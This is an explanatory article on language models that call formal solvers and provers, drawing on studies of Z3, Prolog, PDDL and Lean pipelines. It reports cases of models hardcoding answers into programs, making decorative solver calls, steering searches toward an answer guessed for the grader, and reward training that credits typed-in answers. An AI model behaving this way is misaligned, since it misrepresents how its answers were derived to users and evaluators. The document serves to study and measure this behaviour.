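# When language models call formal solvers and provers without relying on them

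## How a language model hands a question to a solver or prover

A large language model reasons by writing text, but nothing guarantees that each sentence follows logically from the one before. A formal solver is a program that accepts only input in a strict notation and derives its output from that input by fixed rules. In the early 2020s, researchers began combining the two, using the model to translate a question from ordinary language into the notation and the solver to do the deduction.

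Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024), in *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, asked GPT-4 for a four-digit number whose digits decrease from left to right, add up to 20 and include one digit that is four times another, with two further conditions. Reasoning in prose, the model answered 9731, claiming that 3 is four times 1. When it wrote the same conditions as a program in the logic language Prolog, the program returned 9821, which is correct. Newer models are unlikely to make this mistake on such a small puzzle, so the main reasons to use a solver are to handle longer problems and to get an answer that someone else can check.

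A model can also work out an answer in its own text, call a solver anyway, and report the answer it had already reached. The log contains a solver call whether or not the reported answer came from the solver.

### Four steps and one guarantee

A person asks a question, and a language model acting as formalizer writes a formal version of it. The solver runs on that version and returns a verdict. The model or a fixed rule then turns the verdict into the ordinary-language answer that the user sees. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used both methods. A rule is enough to map "entailment" to "true", but a result such as "convertible 1, tractor 2, minivan 3" may need a model to turn it into "the convertible is the oldest".

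*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) splits the same path into three functions: one from language into symbols, one from symbols to a symbolic answer, and one back into language. Chained together, with $Q$ for the question and $A$ for the answer, they give

$$A = T_{\text{out}}(S(T_{\text{in}}(Q)))$$

Only the solver, $S$, provides a mathematical guarantee that its verdict follows from the formal version. That guarantee does not cover whether the formal version matches $Q$ or whether the model reports the verdict.

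Translation often fails for reasons that have little to do with logic. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, had GPT-4o translate the same expert-written logic problems for two tools. 84% of the translations ran in Prover9, a theorem prover, but only 40% ran in the solver Z3. A misplaced plural ending ("Jompuses" for "Jompus") can stop a run. A translation can also run but mean the wrong thing, which is harder to notice because there is no crash.

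### Three chairs in Z3

Z3 is a constraint solver from Microsoft. It takes a set of variables and conditions on them, and tries to find values that meet every condition or show that none exist. This kind of program is called an SMT solver, short for "satisfiability modulo theories". Formulas are satisfiable if some assignment of values makes them all true, and the theories are built-in rules for things like integers and arrays. Z3 searches by trying out truth values and backtracking when they conflict. It returns "sat" with a satisfying assignment, "unsat", or sometimes "unknown".

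Suppose three people take chairs numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Ann sits left of Cy, and Cy sits left of Bob. Who sits where? A genuine formal version in Z3's Python interface looks like this:

```python
from z3 import *

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
s = Solver()
s.add(1 <= ann, ann <= 3, 1 <= bob, bob <= 3, 1 <= cy, cy <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ann, bob, cy))   # one person per chair
s.add(ann < cy)                 # Ann sits left of Cy
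s.add(cy < bob)                 # Cy sits left of Bob

print(s.check())
print(s.model())
```

The program prints "sat" and the assignment Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3. Of the six possible seatings, three put Ann left of Cy, and only one of those also puts Cy left of Bob. Z3's "sat" shows only that at least one solution exists. Adding the condition that at least one person sits somewhere else and running the check again gives "unsat", so there is no other seating.

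The program specifies what counts as a solution, and Z3 finds one, so the seating itself doesn't appear in the source code. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of program declarative. An imperative program, such as plain Python that loops over seatings, specifies how to find a solution, so the model has to design the search itself.

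Suppose the model misreads the last clue and writes `bob < cy`. Z3 again returns "sat", this time with Cy in chair 3, and the result is correct for the constraints in the program. Pan and colleagues found GPT-4 making this kind of mistake in an ordering puzzle, where it confused "above" with "below" and wrote the inequality backwards.

### Prolog, PDDL and Lean

Prolog is a logic-programming language. A program consists of facts and rules, and the user poses a query for the engine to prove. For the chairs, two facts would put Ann left of Cy and Cy left of Bob, and the rule `before(X, Z) :- left(X, Y), left(Y, Z).` would make X come before Z if some Y sits between them. Given the query `before(ann, bob)`, the engine works backwards from the goal, looks for a Y that fits, finds Cy and succeeds. When a choice fails, it backtracks and tries another. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues,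 2026) explains that Prolog treats a negated goal as true whenever it cannot prove the positive one. If the language model omits a fact when translating the question, the engine may therefore return a wrong "no" without an error.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes a planning problem in two files. One lists the available actions, with what each requires and changes, and the other gives the starting state and the goal. A separate program, the planner, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot whose user has spilled a coke and wants the coke thrown away and something to clean with. The language model writes only the goal (coke in the trash, sponge with the user), and the planner works out the eight steps, from finding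 the coke to handing over the sponge.

Lean is a proof assistant, and its main job is checking. Somebody, or some model, writes a statement and a proof of it as code, and a small trusted program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules of the logic. That Ann sits left of Bob is a one-line proof:

```lean
theorem ann_left_of_bob (ann cy bob : Nat)
    (h1 : ann < cy) (h2 : cy < bob) : ann < bob :=
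  Nat.lt_trans h1 h2
```

Here `h1` and `h2` are the two clues, and the last line uses the library fact that "less than" is transitive. When a language model uses Lean, it commonly writes both the statement and the proof, and the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of machine translation into formal languages, likewise notes that translated code that compiles may still misstate the original.

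### What the systems of 2023 promised

Four systems from 2023 set out the division of labour that later work adopted. In all four, the model was meant to translate the question into a program, and the solver to derive the answer from that program.

Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, matched each kind of problem with its own solver. Its reasoning was meant to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but on questions from the US Law School Admission Test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's programs ran at all. When a program failed to run, the system fell back on the model's own step-by-step reasoning in prose. The programs that ran gave the right answer 60% of the time, and the system as a whole scored 43%. That score combines about 20 right answers per hundred questions that came through the solver with about 23 that came from the model reasoning without it.

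In *LINC*, a language model translates a problem into first-order logic and sends the formulas to Prover9, which returns "true", "false" or "uncertain". The final answer is a majority vote over ten translations. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) write that the model "no longer needs to perform any deductive reasoning". They tested whether the prover mattered by having the model write the formulas as before and then supply the label itself. On ProofWriter, a set of machine-made deduction problems, this did no better than asking for the label directly, whereas with Prover9 GPT-3.5 reached 96.4% and GPT-4 reached 98.3%. The prover clearly accounted for the improvement for those models on those problems, at least on average. Its benefit was less clear on the expert-written problems of the FOLIO dataset, where GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% reasoning in prose, a difference that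 was not significant.

In one of LINC's failures, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. Prover9 could not prove that Harry gained knowledge because the translation left out the fact that Harry is a person.

In earlier program-aided systems, the model wrote Python code that laid out the steps for solving the problem, and the interpreter only executed them. In *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote only the constraints, and the solver Z3 did both the planning and the execution. The paper states that the answer is guaranteed correct relative to the specification the model wrote. The system could also decline to answer when the constraints contradicted one another or allowed several answers, whereas a Python interpreter can detect only that code has crashed.

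Lyu and colleagues turned to solvers out of concern about models' explanations. They reproduce a case in which a model, asked how many lego sets John has left, reasons about prices until it arrives at $200 and then declares that the answer is 0. The stated reasoning did not produce the answer. Their remedy, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, has the model write its reasoning as a program and runs the program to get the answer. "Faithful" here means that the explanation reflects how the answer came about, not that a formal version preserves the meaning of the question. They did not claim that the step in which the model writes the program is itself open to inspection. The model could have copied an answer into the program from its own earlier reasoning, and running the program would still return that answer.

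Newer systems let the model revise its program after seeing the solver's output. In PrologMCP, the model sends a program to Prolog through a standard tool interface, reads any errors and repairs the code. Mensfelt and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% this way on 400 rule-based deduction questions. It also scored 100% with extended reasoning in text and no Prolog, and 98.8% with neither. Prolog helped on a harder subset, where the score for reasoning in text dropped to 95%. But when a model gives nearly all the same answers with and without a solver, we can't tell from accuracy whether the model or the solver determined them.

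### When a call is decorative

A call to a solver or prover is decorative if the model would have given the same answer had the call returned a different result.

In the three-chairs case, Z3 returns Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3, and the model reports that seating. Suppose Z3 had returned "unsat" instead, and everything the model had written before that result were the same. If the model would still have reported Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3, the call was decorative, even though the program encoded the problem properly, Z3 really searched, and the answer is right.

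The definition concerns whether the answer depends on the solver's verdict, and does not imply intent or bad practice. A model that overrides a verdict because it found a bug in its own program may be acting sensibly, but the solver still did not decide the answer. Dependence can also be partial. If a model already has an answer but would have reconsidered it had the solver returned "unsat", it has used the solver as a check. Its answer depends on the verdict, though less than if the model had no answer of its own.

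It is easy to confuse three questions about any such answer: whether it is right, whether the formal version matches what the user asked, and whether the solver's result determined the answer. The chairs example is enough to show how they differ.

| What happened | Answer right? | Formal version matches the question? | Solver's result decided the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program; the model reports Z3's seating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
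| Program has `bob < cy` by mistake; the model reports Z3's seating | No | No | Yes |
| Program omits `ann < cy`; Z3 happens to return the right seating, and the model reports it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct program; the model reports a seating it had fixed on beforehand, and would have done so regardless | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program has `bob < cy`; the model ignores Z3 and reports its own, correct seating | Yes | No | No |

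An evaluator who checks only the answer would count four successes and one failure here, but only one of the four is the kind of success the pipeline is designed to produce.

The questions also call for different evidence. Checking whether an answer is correct requires a known answer or a way to test a proposed one. Checking whether two texts mean the same thing is harder. Mensfelt and colleagues note that no program can check this directly, so pipelines use a substitute, such as running the formal version and comparing its output with an expected result. That substitute measures whether the answer is right, and a program that prints a stored answer passes it. In Lean, the kernel can likewise accept a statement that rests on an invented axiom, even when the statement doesn't settle what the user asked. A record of a single run normally can't establish whether the solver's result decided the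 answer, because that depends on what the model would have answered if the result had been different.

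## Solving the problem before the solver is called

Many current models are reasoning models, which write out their working in a reasoning trace before they write a program. Anyone with access to the trace can look for the answer in it. Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 such traces and found that in most of them the model had worked out a full answer before any solver ran.

### What counts as solving

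In the three-chairs puzzle (Ann left of Cy, Cy left of Bob), the solver is supposed to find each person's chair number. Amonkar and colleagues call text in the trace solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns that make up the answer.

The model is solving the puzzle itself when its trace fixes a value that the solver is there to find, as in "Cy has someone on each side, so Cy must be in chair 2". "I need three integers from 1 to 3, all different" doesn't count as solving because it designs the encoding, and "left of means a smaller chair number" doesn't count because it interprets a clue. Interpretation becomes solving only when the model works through the puzzle under each reading of an ambiguous clue and uses the results to pick a reading.

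In one real example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find a half-hour meeting slot on Monday for Emily, Melissa and Frank. Frank did not want to meet after 9:30. In its trace, the model went through the three calendars, noted that Melissa was busy from 9:30, and settled on 9:00 to 9:30. It then wrote a program that solved the problem again by trying each starting minute of the working day, and the program printed the same slot. The model's own solving made up 28% of the trace.

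### Four kinds of program

A model that has solved the puzzle in its trace can still write a program that searches from scratch, or it can write one that copies some or all of the answer from the trace. Amonkar and colleagues sort programs into four kinds on this basis, and the chairs puzzle is small enough to illustrate all four.

A hardcoded program prints an answer that it doesn't compute:

```python
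print("Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3")
```

A version that uses Z3 is harder to spot. The program can state both clues, call `s.check()`, get "sat" back, and then print a seating that the language model typed in, without reading `s.model()`. The log would show a successful solver call, but the call would have no effect on the printed answer.

A partly fixed program does compute the answer, but with some of the trace's decisions written into its source:

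```python
from z3 import *

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
s = Solver()
s.add(1 <= ann, ann <= 3, 1 <= bob, bob <= 3, 1 <= cy, cy <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ann, bob, cy))
s.add(ann < cy, cy < bob)
s.add(ann == 1)        # worked out in the trace, not given in any clue

print(s.check())
print(s.model())
```

Once the model has placed Ann, Z3 has only Bob and Cy left to place. If the model had wrongly put Ann in chair 2, Z3 would have returned "unsat" for a puzzle that has a solution. Working out part of the answer before calling the solver can also be harmless, or even necessary. PDDL can't express some numerical conditions in BlocksWorld, a block-stacking task, so the model has to work out what they imply before it can write the goal.

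A steered program searches properly, but the model has arranged the search so that it ends at the trace's answer. This makes a difference only if the puzzle has several solutions. Without the clue about Cy and Bob, three seatings put Ann left of Cy, and the order of the search decides which one comes out:

```python
from itertools import permutations

for row in permutations(["Ann", "Cy", "Bob"]):   # order copied from the trace
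    if row.index("Ann") < row.index("Cy"):
        print(row)
        break
```

`permutations` first returns the names in the order they were listed, so the loop tries the trace's seating first. If the names were listed alphabetically, the same loop would print Ann, Bob, Cy.

An independent program searches under all the clues and takes nothing from the trace. The first Z3 program in the previous section is one. In plain Python, with both clues restored, it could look like this:

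```python
from itertools import permutations

for row in permutations(["Ann", "Bob", "Cy"]):
    if row.index("Ann") < row.index("Cy") < row.index("Bob"):
        print(row)
        break
```

A steered program can be identical to an independent one. Trying the earliest time slot first, for example, is a reasonable default, and it counts as steering only if the trace shows that the model chose it to reproduce an answer it already had. In one such case, Qwen3.8-27B was asked to plan a meeting. It guessed in its trace which itinerary the grader would expect, then wrote a tie-breaking rule that made the search return it.

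### Two thousand traces and a judge

The problems came from four existing benchmarks, 100 from each. The task in Calendar Scheduling is to find a time slot that suits everyone, and in Meeting Planning it is to plan a day's route around a city to meet as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles, and the task in BlocksWorld is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. For each problem, the model had to write either plain Python or a program in a declarative language, which was PDDL for BlocksWorld and Z3 for the rest. GPT-OSS and Qwen attempted every problem both ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted each problem in only one language, because the model behind its public interface changed partway through the study.

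Except in PDDL, the prompt told the model to write a program that solves the problem "directly rather than solving it yourself in prose". The model therefore went against a mild instruction when it solved problems itself in the Python and Z3 traces.

DeepSeek traces average 26,572 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too many for people to label by hand. Amonkar and colleagues therefore used another model, Gemma 4 31B, as a judge to label the traces paragraph by paragraph. A human annotator who had not seen the judge's labels agreed with it on 103 of 110 paragraphs. The evidence for the program labels is weaker. The judge matched 19 of 20 labels from a second model, and 38 of 40 from a human who had already seen the judge's reasons. The finding that models solve problems in their traces is therefore better supported than the exact count of programs of each kind.

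### How much solving, and what it changed

Under this standard prompt, 85% of traces contained solver-like text, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. It was usually more than a stray sentence, making up at least 2% of the text in all but 29 of the 1,699 traces that contained any. In 77% of all traces, the solver-like paragraphs alone stated a complete answer. The exception was BlocksWorld in PDDL, where about half the traces contained solver-like text and it took up little space.

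The average number of solver-like tokens rose with problem size. On Meeting Planning, it rose from 3,873 for the smallest third of problems to 10,971 for the largest third, and on ZebraLogic from 532 to 4,148. Handing the search to a solver should save the most on the largest problems.

Solving the problem in the trace rarely changed the result. Among runs that did so, the program still computed the answer from scratch in 89% of cases for DeepSeek and 77% for the other two models. When the trace already contained a complete answer and the program computed its own, the two matched exactly 88% of the time. More solving in the trace was not associated with better programs. Amonkar and colleagues compared runs on the same problem and estimate that ten extra percentage points of solver-like text raise the chance of a correct program by 0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.1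 to +2.2.

Programs crashed more often when the trace contained no solving (25% versus 12%), so working through the problem may help a model write code that runs. But hiding the problem's values from the model until run time removed nearly all the solving without lowering accuracy.

By the previous section's definition, most of these programs were not decorative. The models duplicated the solver's work but could not replace the program's output, which was the final answer. If an independent program's search had produced a different result, the answer would have changed too. In a system such as PrologMCP, the model reads the solver's output before writing the reply, so it can disregard that output and give an answer it already had. The study did not cover this arrangement.

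### What happens to a wrong answer

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) contained something taken from the trace's answer. The table shows how each kind performed when that answer was complete but wrong.

| Kind of program | Programs that ran | Correct despite a wrong answer in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

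A program with a hardcoded answer can't be more accurate than that answer. Independent programs recovered from the trace's wrong answer in 32% of cases, which is the practical benefit of running a search. But 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, even though the judge found no copying. The judge may have missed some subtle copying. A misread question would also produce this pattern, because a model that reads a clue backwards may solve the wrong puzzle in its trace and then write the same mistake into an otherwise sound program. Agreement between the trace and the solver is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because the same model read the question for both.

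GPT-OSS wrote all 47 of the hardcoded programs, 40 for Meeting Planning and seven for BlocksWorld, all in plain Python, so 47 in 1,791 is not a general rate for language models. The judge found no Z3 program that ran the solver and then printed a typed-in answer. When models did carry answers over into Z3 and PDDL, they mostly fixed part of the solution in advance.

Scoring programs by their output can't detect this. When the trace's answer was right, each kind of program passed at least 93% of the time, and all 26 hardcoded ones passed. A benchmark would count those 26 as successful formalizations, although their success reflects how well GPT-OSS plans meetings in prose.

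A hardcoded answer may not matter to a user who only wants a valid itinerary, since anyone can check an itinerary against the conditions. It matters more when the claim is that no seating exists, that a seating is the only one, or that no route meets more friends. Checking one answer can't settle these claims, because they depend on a search of all the alternatives, which a hardcoded program doesn't perform.

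Reading the code helps, but hardcoding can be well disguised. The same group had already reported hard-coded solutions in a study of formalizers first released in 2025 and later revised. One example is a program by OpenAI's o3-mini for a 16-day trip with seven days in Bucharest, seven in Lyon and four in Porto, where a day of travel counts for both cities. Its `compute_itinerary` function first stores the trip's length and the days for each city in named variables. The comments then contain the reasoning that puts the flights on days 7 and 13. The code below them returns an itinerary with the day ranges typed in as text and never uses the variables, so changing `days_in_lyon` from 7 to 5 would not change the output.

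In that earlier study, the researchers manually read 160 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They judged fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's to be sound. In most of the rest, the model had searched and backtracked through possible answers instead of formalizing the problem.

### Why Python draws more solving than Z3 or PDDL

GPT-OSS and Qwen both generally did more solving in the trace when they had to write Python than when they had to write Z3 or PDDL for the same problems. The gap was widest on Meeting Planning, where the solver-like share of the trace was 20 percentage points higher with Python than with Z3. The difference was 6 points on Calendar Scheduling and 3 points on ZebraLogic. On BlocksWorld, the share was 16 points higher with Python than with PDDL.

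The likely reason is that the languages leave different amounts of the search to the model. For Meeting Planning in Z3, the model encodes the opening hours and travel times, and the solver finds the order of visits. In Python, the model has to write a search over possible orders, and picking one good order by hand is easier. Finding a slot in a calendar takes only a simple loop, so the shortcut saves little work and the gap is small. The BlocksWorld comparison is less controlled because only the PDDL prompt included a reference file with the starting and goal states.

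A declarative language has drawbacks too. When Qwen wrote Z3 programs for Meeting Planning, 71 out of 100 produced no usable output, and most of Qwen's failures in Z3 came from calls to functions that Z3 doesn't have.

### What a trace can't show

Amonkar and colleagues could study only models whose full reasoning traces are available. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini return at most a summary through their APIs, and a summary may leave out the passage where the model found the answer. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on those models, so it is unknown how often they solve a problem before formalizing it.

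Even a full trace records only what the model wrote down, so the model may have had an answer before it wrote the program even if the trace contains no solver-like text. The inheritance labels have a similar weakness because the judge assigned them by comparing the trace with the program, and a resemblance between the two doesn't prove that one caused the other. The study also used only one run per problem and setting, and it covers only constraint problems, so results for theorem proving could be quite different.

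### The same habit with other tools

Other groups have described similar behaviour with Python interpreters, on tasks other than formalization. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, describe models that finish a mathematical derivation in prose and then run code only to confirm it. They also describe a model that makes an arithmetic mistake in prose and copies the wrong number into its code as a constant. The interpreter can't detect the mistake because the code is valid. *CodeSteer* (2025) presents a system that guides a model between prose and code, and reports that the model often wrote "text-like code that hard-codes answers". The system includes a checker that assesses the code's complexity to help catch such programs.

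The most detailed figures come from agents that work with images. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent asked what a glove in a photograph is made of. The agent writes code that reloads the photograph and displays it unchanged, then answers. The paper compares each of two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with the same agent told not to use tools and with a separate model trained without tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of these two alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

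Despite that overlap, the model may still have relied on its tool calls, just as a person who can add up a bill mentally may still rely on a calculator. Comparing the answers given with and without tools is more informative. On the problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it was right and the tool-free version wrong in 9.3% of cases, and the reverse was true in 9.4%, so the tools produced no net gain in accuracy on those problems.

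None of this holds when the problem is too hard for the model to solve in text. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on 329 combinatorial problems, many of which ask for an object that satisfies a list of conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.5% without tools and 70.5% with a Python sandbox in which it could write and run solver encodings. Without the sandbox, it tended to settle on objects that broke the conditions. The 52-point gain is hard to explain unless the tool supplied answers the model didn't have. The risk that a model will call a solver without relying on it is mainly limited to problems it can already solve without help, and the range of such problems grows as models improve.

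### When the tool does the work and the argument gets worse

The reverse can also happen. The tool produces the answer, the model relies on it, and the written argument no longer supports the conclusion. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia, meaning that access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. One of their examples asks for the minimum of

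$$\frac{a}{b^3+4}+\frac{b}{c^3+4}+\frac{c}{d^3+4}+\frac{d}{a^3+4}$$

where the four variables are non-negative and add up to 4. Without tools, the model looked for a minimum inside the permitted region, then examined the boundary, where at least one variable is zero, and arrived at 2/3. This is a sketch rather than a full proof, but it tries to cover every case. With a code interpreter, the same model ran a numerical check that gave 2/3, sampled other values at random, found nothing smaller and declared 2/3 the global minimum. The answer is right, but no amount of sampling can rule out a smaller value somewhere else.

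Code can sometimes replace an argument completely. A loop over all six seatings in the chairs puzzle proves which ones work, and an "unsat" result from Z3 proves that the constraints it received can't all be satisfied. The model's mistake in the example was treating a partial search as exhaustive.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python useful but not enough. They ran seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter. With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.6% to 43.3%, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. To assess the reasoning, they kept only the correct answers and had GPT-5 compare each model's two solutions. The solutions written without the interpreter won 52.4% of these comparisons on average.

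The paper's abstract reports two larger figures, which come from different models. Tools raise accuracy by as much as 19.3 points, and models without tools win up to 41.5% more often on reasoning. The 19.3-point gain is o4-mini's, and GPT-5 slightly preferred the solutions o4-mini wrote with the tool. The 41.5% comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell a little when it had the interpreter. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest gain in accuracy, 12.5 points, and GPT-5 clearly preferred its solutions with the tool. So the comparisons don't show that the models whose accuracy rose most with the interpreter reasoned worse with it.

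Results were more consistent on another measure. With the interpreter, all seven models left out more of the steps in the reference solution, 48.8% on average against 45.9% without it. The difference is small, and a valid proof that takes another route also scores worse on this measure. Unjustified leaps of logic also became more common in all seven models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, all with correct answers, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because they selected these solutions for looking suspicious, the rate is weak evidence of how common the problem is overall.

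They then told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. Its solutions with the tool then won 52.7% of comparisons against those without it, up from 45.6%. But its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, erasing most of the gain from the interpreter. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions raised the win rate to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%.

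## How training rewards produce token use of a formal tool

Prompts affect how much of a problem a model leaves to a tool, and so does training, which makes some kinds of response more likely and others less. For mathematics, code and logic, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt and returns a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest version, which pays 1 if the response $y$ matches the reference answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise:

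$$R_{\text{correct}}(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$$

The paper calls such rewards "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy" (the model in training). That is fair for the answer itself, since the model earns nothing for a wrong number. But it earns the same reward whether Prolog derived the number or the model typed it in.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. It samples several responses to the same question and compares them with one another. As Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, write it, response $i$ in a group of $G$ has the advantage

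$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in a response if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. The prose and the program in a response share one advantage, so the algorithm can't credit them separately.

Suppose a model answers a word problem four times. Two attempts return the right number and earn 2 each, one returns a wrong number and earns 1, and one produces a program that runs without returning a number and earns 0.5. The mean reward is 1.375 and the sample standard deviation is 0.75.

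| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in prose and types the answer into the program | 2 | +0.83 |
| Writes out the whole problem in Prolog, correctly | 2 | +0.83 |
| Writes out the whole problem with a mistake and gets a wrong number | 1 | −0.50 |
| Writes out the whole problem, but the program returns no number | 0.5 | −1.17 |

The correct full program scores the same as the typed-in answer. But the advantages of the three full programs add up to −0.83, so on balance the update discourages what they have in common, including writing out the problem in Prolog. This happens because typing in the answer has fewer ways to go wrong, not because the reward favours prose. Outcome-only rewards are also a suspected cause of the idle image-tool calls described earlier.

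If all four responses had earned 2, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training skips a step when this happens to every group in the batch.

### Teaching a small model to write Prolog

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Poech (2025) used GRPO to train the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They took a reference Prolog program for each of 7,473 problems from an existing dataset. When they ran the programs, 15 results disagreed with GSM8K's answers. They corrected these 15 errors, 14 of which were in GSM8K. Most of the experiments used 1,750 problems for training and 375 for validation.

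The model writes a reasoning section and then a program, and Prolog runs the program's `solve` clause to get the answer. Four prompts asked for this in different ways:

- The minimal prompt shows only a bare template.
- The layout prompt asks for numbered reasoning steps and a program that computes the answer with arithmetic constraints, which go inside curly braces.
- The declare prompt also requires a named fact for every number in the problem.
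- The review prompt is the layout prompt plus an instruction to check the reasoning before writing the program.

Training used three sets of rewards. The basic set gave up to 2 points for correctness, on the scale used in the example above, and up to 2.5 for Prolog syntax and the right layout. Another set added a reward for resembling the reference program, measured by overall textual similarity and by shared predicate names (a predicate is a named fact or rule). The last set added a reward for program structure and a penalty for hard-coded answers. During training, it also raised the weight of correctness from 15% to 45% of the total and the weight of structure from 15% to 25%.

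At test time the model had either one try or up to 20. When it had up to 20, the loop stopped at the first program that returned a number, even if the number was wrong. A program counted as structurally valid if it had at least one predicate besides `solve` and at least one constraint in braces. The table's figures are all percentages of the 375 validation problems.

| Prompt | Rewards | Accuracy, one try | Valid structure, one try | Accuracy, up to 20 tries | Valid structure, up to 20 tries |
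|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Basic | 77.9 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 0.3 |
| Minimal | With similarity | 80.3 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 0.3 |
| Minimal | With structure | 82.7 | 0.3 | 82.9 | 0.0 |
| Layout | Basic | 85.3 | 1.1 | 89.9 | 1.6 |
| Layout | With similarity | 73.6 | 3.2 | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| Layout | With structure | 64.3 | 66.9 | 83.7 | 89.6 |
| Declare | Basic | 34.4 | 49.6 | 66.9 | 94.7 |
| Declare | With similarity | 33.1 | 46.4 | 73.6 | 92.5 |
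| Declare | With structure | 26.3 | 42.4 | 62.4 | 90.4 |
| Review | Basic | 74.4 | 0.8 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
| Review | With similarity | 79.7 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 0.3 |
| Review | With structure | 72.0 | 76.3 | 87.7 | 91.5 |

The most accurate configuration, which combined the layout prompt with basic rewards and 20 tries, produced almost no structured programs. Mellgren and colleagues found in its logs that the model did its intermediate reasoning in prose and used Prolog only for the final computation.

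### Two programs

Sometimes Prolog did not get even the final computation. One problem asks how many of 60 cakes Louise still has to bake after three rounds of baking. Trained with the layout prompt and basic rewards, the model worked through seven steps in prose, reached 10, and wrote this:

```prolog
:- use_module(library(clpq)).

solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

This program is hardcoded, but it contains the library import, `solve` clause and full stops that the syntax reward checks for. An auditor who wants to know why the answer is 10 has to rely on the prose, because the Prolog doesn't explain it.

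The declare prompt led to a different kind of program. Walter works five days a week, four hours a day, at $5 an hour, and sets aside three quarters of his pay for school. With shortened variable names and added comments, the model's program reads:

```prolog
:- use_module(library(clpq)).

working_days(Walter, 5).           % per week
hours_per_day(Walter, 4).
hourly_wage(Walter, 5).            % dollars
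schooling_fraction(Walter, 3/4).

solve(S) :-
    working_days(Walter, D), hours_per_day(Walter, H),
    hourly_wage(Walter, W), schooling_fraction(Walter, F),
    {S = F * (D * H * W)}.
```

Anyone can compare these facts with the question, change one and run the program again. But Prolog treats capitalized names as variables, so the first fact mistakenly means that everybody works five days a week. The answer is still right because the problem has only one worker. The model had already worked out Walter's weekly pay of $100 in prose, so Prolog mostly repeated the model's work.

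This program came from training with the basic rewards. Nothing in them asked for named facts, so the prompt must have been responsible.

### How much accuracy the structure cost

With the layout prompt and 20 tries, switching from basic rewards to the set that rewards structure raised valid structure from 1.6% to 89.6% and lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 83.7%. With the review prompt, the same switch raised structure from 1.3% to 91.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, or three problems out of 375, which could easily be chance. So a large gain in structure doesn't always reduce accuracy much, at least when the model can retry.

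The comparison also doesn't isolate the structure reward, because the set that contains it gives correctness less weight early in training.

Mellgren and colleagues make the trade-off look steeper by comparing the layout prompt with basic rewards (89.9%) to the declare prompt with similarity rewards (73.6%), so both the prompt and the rewards differ. They also credit the structure rewards with raising valid structure under the declare prompt from 49.6% to 94.7%, but in their table both figures come from the basic rewards, 49.6% with a single try and 94.7% with up to 20.

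Part of the accuracy loss comes from a small model's trouble with Prolog. Under the declare prompt with basic rewards, retrying raised accuracy from 34.4% to 66.9%. Retrying replaces only programs that return no number, so at least about half the failures were of that kind. A model that writes Prolog more reliably would probably lose less accuracy.

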